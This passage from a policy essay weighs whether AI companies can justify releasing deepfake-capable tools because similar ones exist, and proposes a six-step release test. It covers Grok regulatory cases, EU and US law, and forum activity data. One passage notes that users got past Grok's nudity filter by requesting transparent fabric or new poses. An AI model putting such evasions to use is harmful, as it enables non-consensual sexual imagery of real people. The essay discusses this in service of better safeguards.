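Parfit adds that someone who does the best act available to them, given what everyone else is doing, may still fail to do what they ought. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and if they could persuade the group to do so, they ought to persuade it. This principle matters more for an incumbent than for a small developer. Hindriks similarly argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that people are obliged to contribute to a shared outcome only if the prospect of bringing it about is good enough and they can raise its probability to an appropriate extent.

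Both conditions depend on influence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an industry-wide refusal to offer undressing features would spare 100,000 people a year from having fakes made of them. If a famous company's public refusal raises the chance of this by two percentage points, it spares 2,000 people a year on average, while a student's refusal that raises it by one in a million spares a tenth of a person. The company therefore has a much stronger duty to refuse, and explaining this requires no special rule for large companies. Likewise, Glover's scientist would have a stronger duty to refuse publicly as a Nobel laureate than as an unknown graduate, because the refusal could do far more.

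An incumbent could reply that it has less influence than people assume, and voice cloning offers some support for this. OpenAI publicly held back Voice Engine in 2024, yet most of the services Consumer Reports tested a year later still required users to do little more than tick a box. If a company's refusal does not persuade others to refuse, Parfit's principle does not require it, although there may be other reasons to refuse.

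A company's influence can also be a reason to release a product. A company that launches a voice-cloning tool with a strict consent check might do more to raise standards than one that stays out of the market, if customers come to expect the check and rivals copy it. And a company can try to persuade others whatever it does with its own product. Anthropic's 2025 clause about competitors, for example, paired lower safeguards with a commitment to press for regulation. That commitment is close to the duty Parfit describes, but lobbying fulfills the duty only if it has a real chance of success.

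## Release tests that count effort, reach and norms

A large company can do more harm and more good with an old capability than a small site can, so somebody should estimate the effects before a release. California law lets developers of the largest AI models disregard some dangers when the information involved is already public, whereas the European Union and Britain require a platform to assess an important new feature even if small sites have offered the same thing for years.

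### New information or a changed service

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the term excludes risks from information a model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. That other source can't itself be a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, legislators added this exemption in the same round of amendments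 that dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The exemption resembles the "already out there" defence but is narrower. It covers only information, so a developer could not easily use it to excuse software that carries out an attack by itself. A developer also can't cite a rival's model, so the baseline does not rise with every release. A court might also decide that facts scattered across a hundred papers are not in "substantially similar form" to one set of instructions written for a particular reader's equipment.

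Once information qualifies for the exemption, however, the number of people who will receive it no longer matters. If 200 people a year find a dangerous recipe on an obscure website and a chatbot would explain it to 200,000, the developer could leave the whole increase out of its assessment. This may be acceptable when the concern is rare, determined attackers, who would search for the recipe anyway. But a similar exemption in a law about fake nudes would excuse nearly every undressing tool.

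The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes the other approach. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their service every year, and again before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a company to reassess the risks before it significantly changes its service. The company must consider who its users are and how easily, quickly and widely the service can spread illegal content.

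Both duties arise from a change to a particular service, so they apply whether or not the capability is new. The messaging company in the earlier example would have to estimate what its users will do with the face-swapping button and whom they might hurt, even if a small website had offered the same program since 2018. The program's availability there would not show how the company's own users will behave.

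This approach can miss substitution. In the most favourable version of the example, the button draws away all the website's customers and the total number of non-consensual videos falls from 1,000 a month to 500. A company that assesses only its own service would record an increase from zero to 500.

The EU also has a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the final version, from July 2025, a developer can do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that it knows well enough to judge. An open-weight model can be used for this comparison because the developer can examine its weights. But the developer must have no good reason to think the other model's risks are unacceptable, and must know of no difference between the two that would raise the risk. The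 usual defence, that other companies have already released unsafe models, therefore does not qualify a developer for less testing.

### Regulators and Grok

X was already subject to the DSA when Grok began generating images that undressed people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. One of the reports also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The law required X to assess the right risks, but X decided which parts of its business to examine and rated the risks itself.

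The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not announced a decision by early December. Any penalty would probably face a long challenge. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over separate matters, including its blue checkmarks, and X asked an EU court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department intervened on X's side (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

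Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an inquiry after reports that Grok was producing sexual deepfakes of adults and children, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates in October and appears not to have reached a decision since. That month Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote to a House of Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*) to explain why Ofcom finds it hard to act fast. The regulator has to go to court to disrupt a service, for instance by blocking it, and even an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested a new power to order temporary changes in urgent cases.

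Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, finding on 11 June 2026 that the Grok deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). His investigation considered whether the companies had obtained "valid consent" to use people's personal information in this way (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*). Whether a woman agreed to let Grok alter her photograph does not depend on other companies' products.

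| Case | What is at issue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | Open since January |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content | Open in October, no decision apparent since |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Whether the companies had valid consent | Violation found in June |
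| Virginia and Oregon | Whether Musk's companies broke the law over the images | Filed in November, no ruling apparent |

None of these cases depends on whether Grok could do anything new. In another lawsuit that Vergnolle cites, the plaintiffs claim that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". This seems a fair reply to the "already out there" defence, because a company that uses other people's tools as its baseline can hardly object to being compared with their safeguards too.

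### Laws against sharing and against the tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law against non-consensual intimate imagery, targets people who publish the images and platforms that fail to remove them. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes closed a week later, but neither event suppressed activity on the three forums that Cuevas and Ribeiro studied in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They estimated what would otherwise have happened from a weighted mix of each forum's other pornographic sections, choosing weights that made the mix match the fakes section before April.

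Over the next 23 weeks, the fakes section of one forum had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. On a second forum, the section for AI-generated images had 103 more posts a week, while sections for celebrities and other fakes showed no significant change. A 4chan board for adult requests had 3,294 more posts a week. Cuevas and Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads there and found that 86 percent were requests for fakes.

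Some of the increase must have come from former MrDeepFakes users, but probably not all of it. That site averaged roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), far fewer than the 737 extra posts on the first forum alone. The comparison is rough because MrDeepFakes may have been busier towards the end, and a video takes more work than a picture.

The study can't separate the law's effect from that of the closure. Activity on the first forum had also begun to rise in March, before either event, and a breakdown had taken 4chan offline for much of April. More importantly, the data end in September 2025, and platforms did not have to remove images on request until 19 May 2026. The study therefore could not test the removal duty, though it shows that a new law and the loss of a major site did not deter these users. Medeiros and colleagues add that forum users know the act holds only sharers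 and platforms liable. People who teach the techniques, advertise the tools or request a fake can carry on.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without explicit consent. The ban applies to a provider if generating such images is the system's purpose. It also applies if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Large companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

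This is close to a release test that counts effort, since a provider's duty depends partly on how easily people can misuse the system. But two important cases are unclear. Many of the pictures that made Grok notorious showed women in bikinis or underwear, which may not count as showing intimate parts. And an open-weight image model may need a small add-on file before it can undress a particular person. A court would have to decide whether adding a file that takes minutes to download is a "significant" modification. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

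NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. Together the leading sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. A single day is too short to judge a ban, but this suggests that it will work best against companies that European courts can easily reach. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such tools from spreading. If those companies act, the ban could reduce the sites' audience even where nobody can fine the operators.

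### A release test

Published proposals and these laws contain most of the parts of a better test for companies. Put together, they give six steps:

1. *Fix the baseline.* The company names a date and compares the total risk with what existed then, however many rivals have released similar products since.
2. *Forecast users and attempts.* It publishes low, middle and high estimates of how many people will use the feature, how many will try to misuse it, and how many of those would have used another tool.
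3. *Count the steps removed.* It lists what a misuser has to do now, from finding a tool to publishing the result, and what they would have to do after the release.
4. *Decide separately about generation and posting.* Permission to make an image does not imply that the product should publish it.
5. *Start small, with stopping rules.* Before launch, the company writes down which results will make it pause, and who can order the pause.
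6. *Publish misuse rates.* Outsiders get the number of violations, the number of uses and the definitions, and independent auditors check them.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) support the first step by recommending that risks be compared with appropriate base cases and that limits include a margin of safety, because estimates are uncertain. Solaiman and colleagues support the forecast by arguing that the number of people who can use a system affects how well anyone can manage its misuse. Fontana and colleagues are the source for the steps from finding a tool to publishing a fake. They also call for independent audits, better ways for victims to report images, and safeguards that consider a whole conversation instead of one instruction at a time.

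A limited launch can show how often people misuse a product, but the company has to choose its size with care. Suppose it will accept at most one non-consensual sexual image in 100,000, and that a trial produces 300,000 images without one. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 5%

so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below its limit. But if the full product makes 100 million images a month, the same limit allows 1,000 non-consensual images every month. To be equally confident of fewer than 100, the company would need about 3 million images without a violation, and reviewers who miss nothing. A limit on the rate is therefore not enough, and the company should also set a limit on the total.

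The choice of participants also matters. Technology companies often try out a feature on a random 1 percent of users, which would hide the effect of public imitation. In an earlier example, each public fake led on average to half another one, so 10,000 unprompted fakes became 20,000. A random trial would produce 100 unprompted fakes, but these would lead to less than one more, because 99 in 100 of the people who saw them couldn't make their own. The company would then forecast about 10,000 fakes for the full launch, half the true number. It could avoid this error by launching to everyone in one small country. Testers should first check the filters with pictures of invented people, so that members of the public aren't the first to be harmed if the filters fail.

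The company could also study norms in the launch country. It could pay independent researchers to ask people there, and in a similar country without the feature, how many of their friends they think have made a sexual fake and whether their friends would disapprove of making one. If the answers diverge after the launch, the feature may be changing the norm. Raman and colleagues include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" in their definition of intolerable risk, but they give no simple way to measure it. In the meantime, a company can take easy precautions, such as not joking about misuse when it promotes the feature.

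Published figures should include both the rate and the total number of violations, since the rate can fall while the total rises. They should also show how quickly the company handles complaints. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks. X was evidently able to remove such pictures quickly, since it did so in response to copyright complaints.

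### Three products

The test gives different results for three products that somebody could defend by saying the capability already exists.

| | Image editor that could undress people | Own-voice translation | Open-weight image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps removed for a misuser | Nearly all, if it works on strangers' posts | Hardly any | Few at first, more once somebody builds an app |
| Whom to forecast | Everyone on the platform | People in meetings | Downloaders and users of every app built on it |
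| Generation and posting | Refuse undressing, keep other edits private by default | Only people in the meeting hear it | Outside the developer's control |
| Limited launch | One small country | A few organisations | A hosted version first |
| Misuse data | Logs and outside audits | Complaints of impersonation | Downloads and add-ons, but not images |

An image editor could pass with restrictions. Most edits are harmless, and the company can block edits that expose people's bodies while still letting users change the sky. The restrictions should cover more than nudity, since users got round Grok's filter by asking for transparent fabric or a new pose. If the editor works on photographs that other people have posted, the company should ask for the posters' permission or at least keep the result private unless the user chooses to publish it.

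Own-voice translation should pass quickly, because it gives an impostor almost nothing and reaches only people already in the meeting. A company might need only a few weeks of testing with some business customers to find mistranslations and see whether people understand the settings. It should also leave voice copying off until each speaker turns it on.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because a stopping rule cannot work once the weights are public. The developer can run a hosted version first and watch how people misuse it, but the forecast must also include the apps and add-ons that others will build, as the rush of celebrity add-ons for Flux showed. The developer could leave nude pictures out of the training data, so that misusers would at least have to add the ability themselves. If the high estimate of misuse is still above the limit, the developer should keep the model on its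 own servers. If other open models already do the same thing equally well and equally easily, the release may add little, but the developer should then publish comparisons with both what existed on the fixed date and what exists today.

### What companies could object

Adoption is hard to forecast, as Sora's quick rise and fall showed. But a company that limits the number of users does not need an accurate forecast, because it already knows the maximum. Stopping rules also help when a forecast fails. During Grok's surge, a rule to pause public editing whenever daily image output tripled would probably have taken effect within days, whatever anyone at X had predicted.

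Critics of such tests can fairly say that a launch's effect on norms is speculative, and it would be wrong to block a useful product because of that effect alone. The evidence does justify small precautions, such as keeping results private by default, and collecting better evidence. If companies ran the surveys with every major launch, within a few years they would have data on how launches affect norms.

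The complaint about unequal burdens is harder to answer, because a test like this would mostly bind companies that obey the law, while many undressing sites ignore it. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the DSA can apply to an AI tool inside a large platform but not to a separate undressing app. Griffiths told the Lords committee that fines can be particularly hard to collect from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. If the burden drives careful companies out of a market such as voice cloning, honest customers will have to use careless companies.

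One partial remedy is to base the work required on the forecast number of users instead of the company's size or reputation. A start-up with 5,000 users might complete a two-page form, while a site with millions of visitors would face the whole test even if it had three employees. The AI Act already adjusts its penalties. A small firm's maximum fine is the lower of €35 million and 7 percent of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million risks up to €70,000, while one with €100 billion risks up to €7 billion. Sites that ignore every rule need other measures, such as pressure on the app stores, search engines and payment companies that bring them customers. The difficulty of catching an anonymous website would still be a poor reason to exempt X, which could show a fake to far more people.

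Delay also has drawbacks. If 50 million people would enjoy a photo editor, a six-week trial makes nearly all of them wait six weeks for it. For most features this is a small loss, and a company can shorten the wait by quickly reviewing narrow designs like own-voice translation. But a person with a progressive disease might lose the ability to record their voice within those six weeks. A company can address this by choosing its first users by need, such as by offering a voice-cloning trial to patients through hospitals that can confirm who they are.
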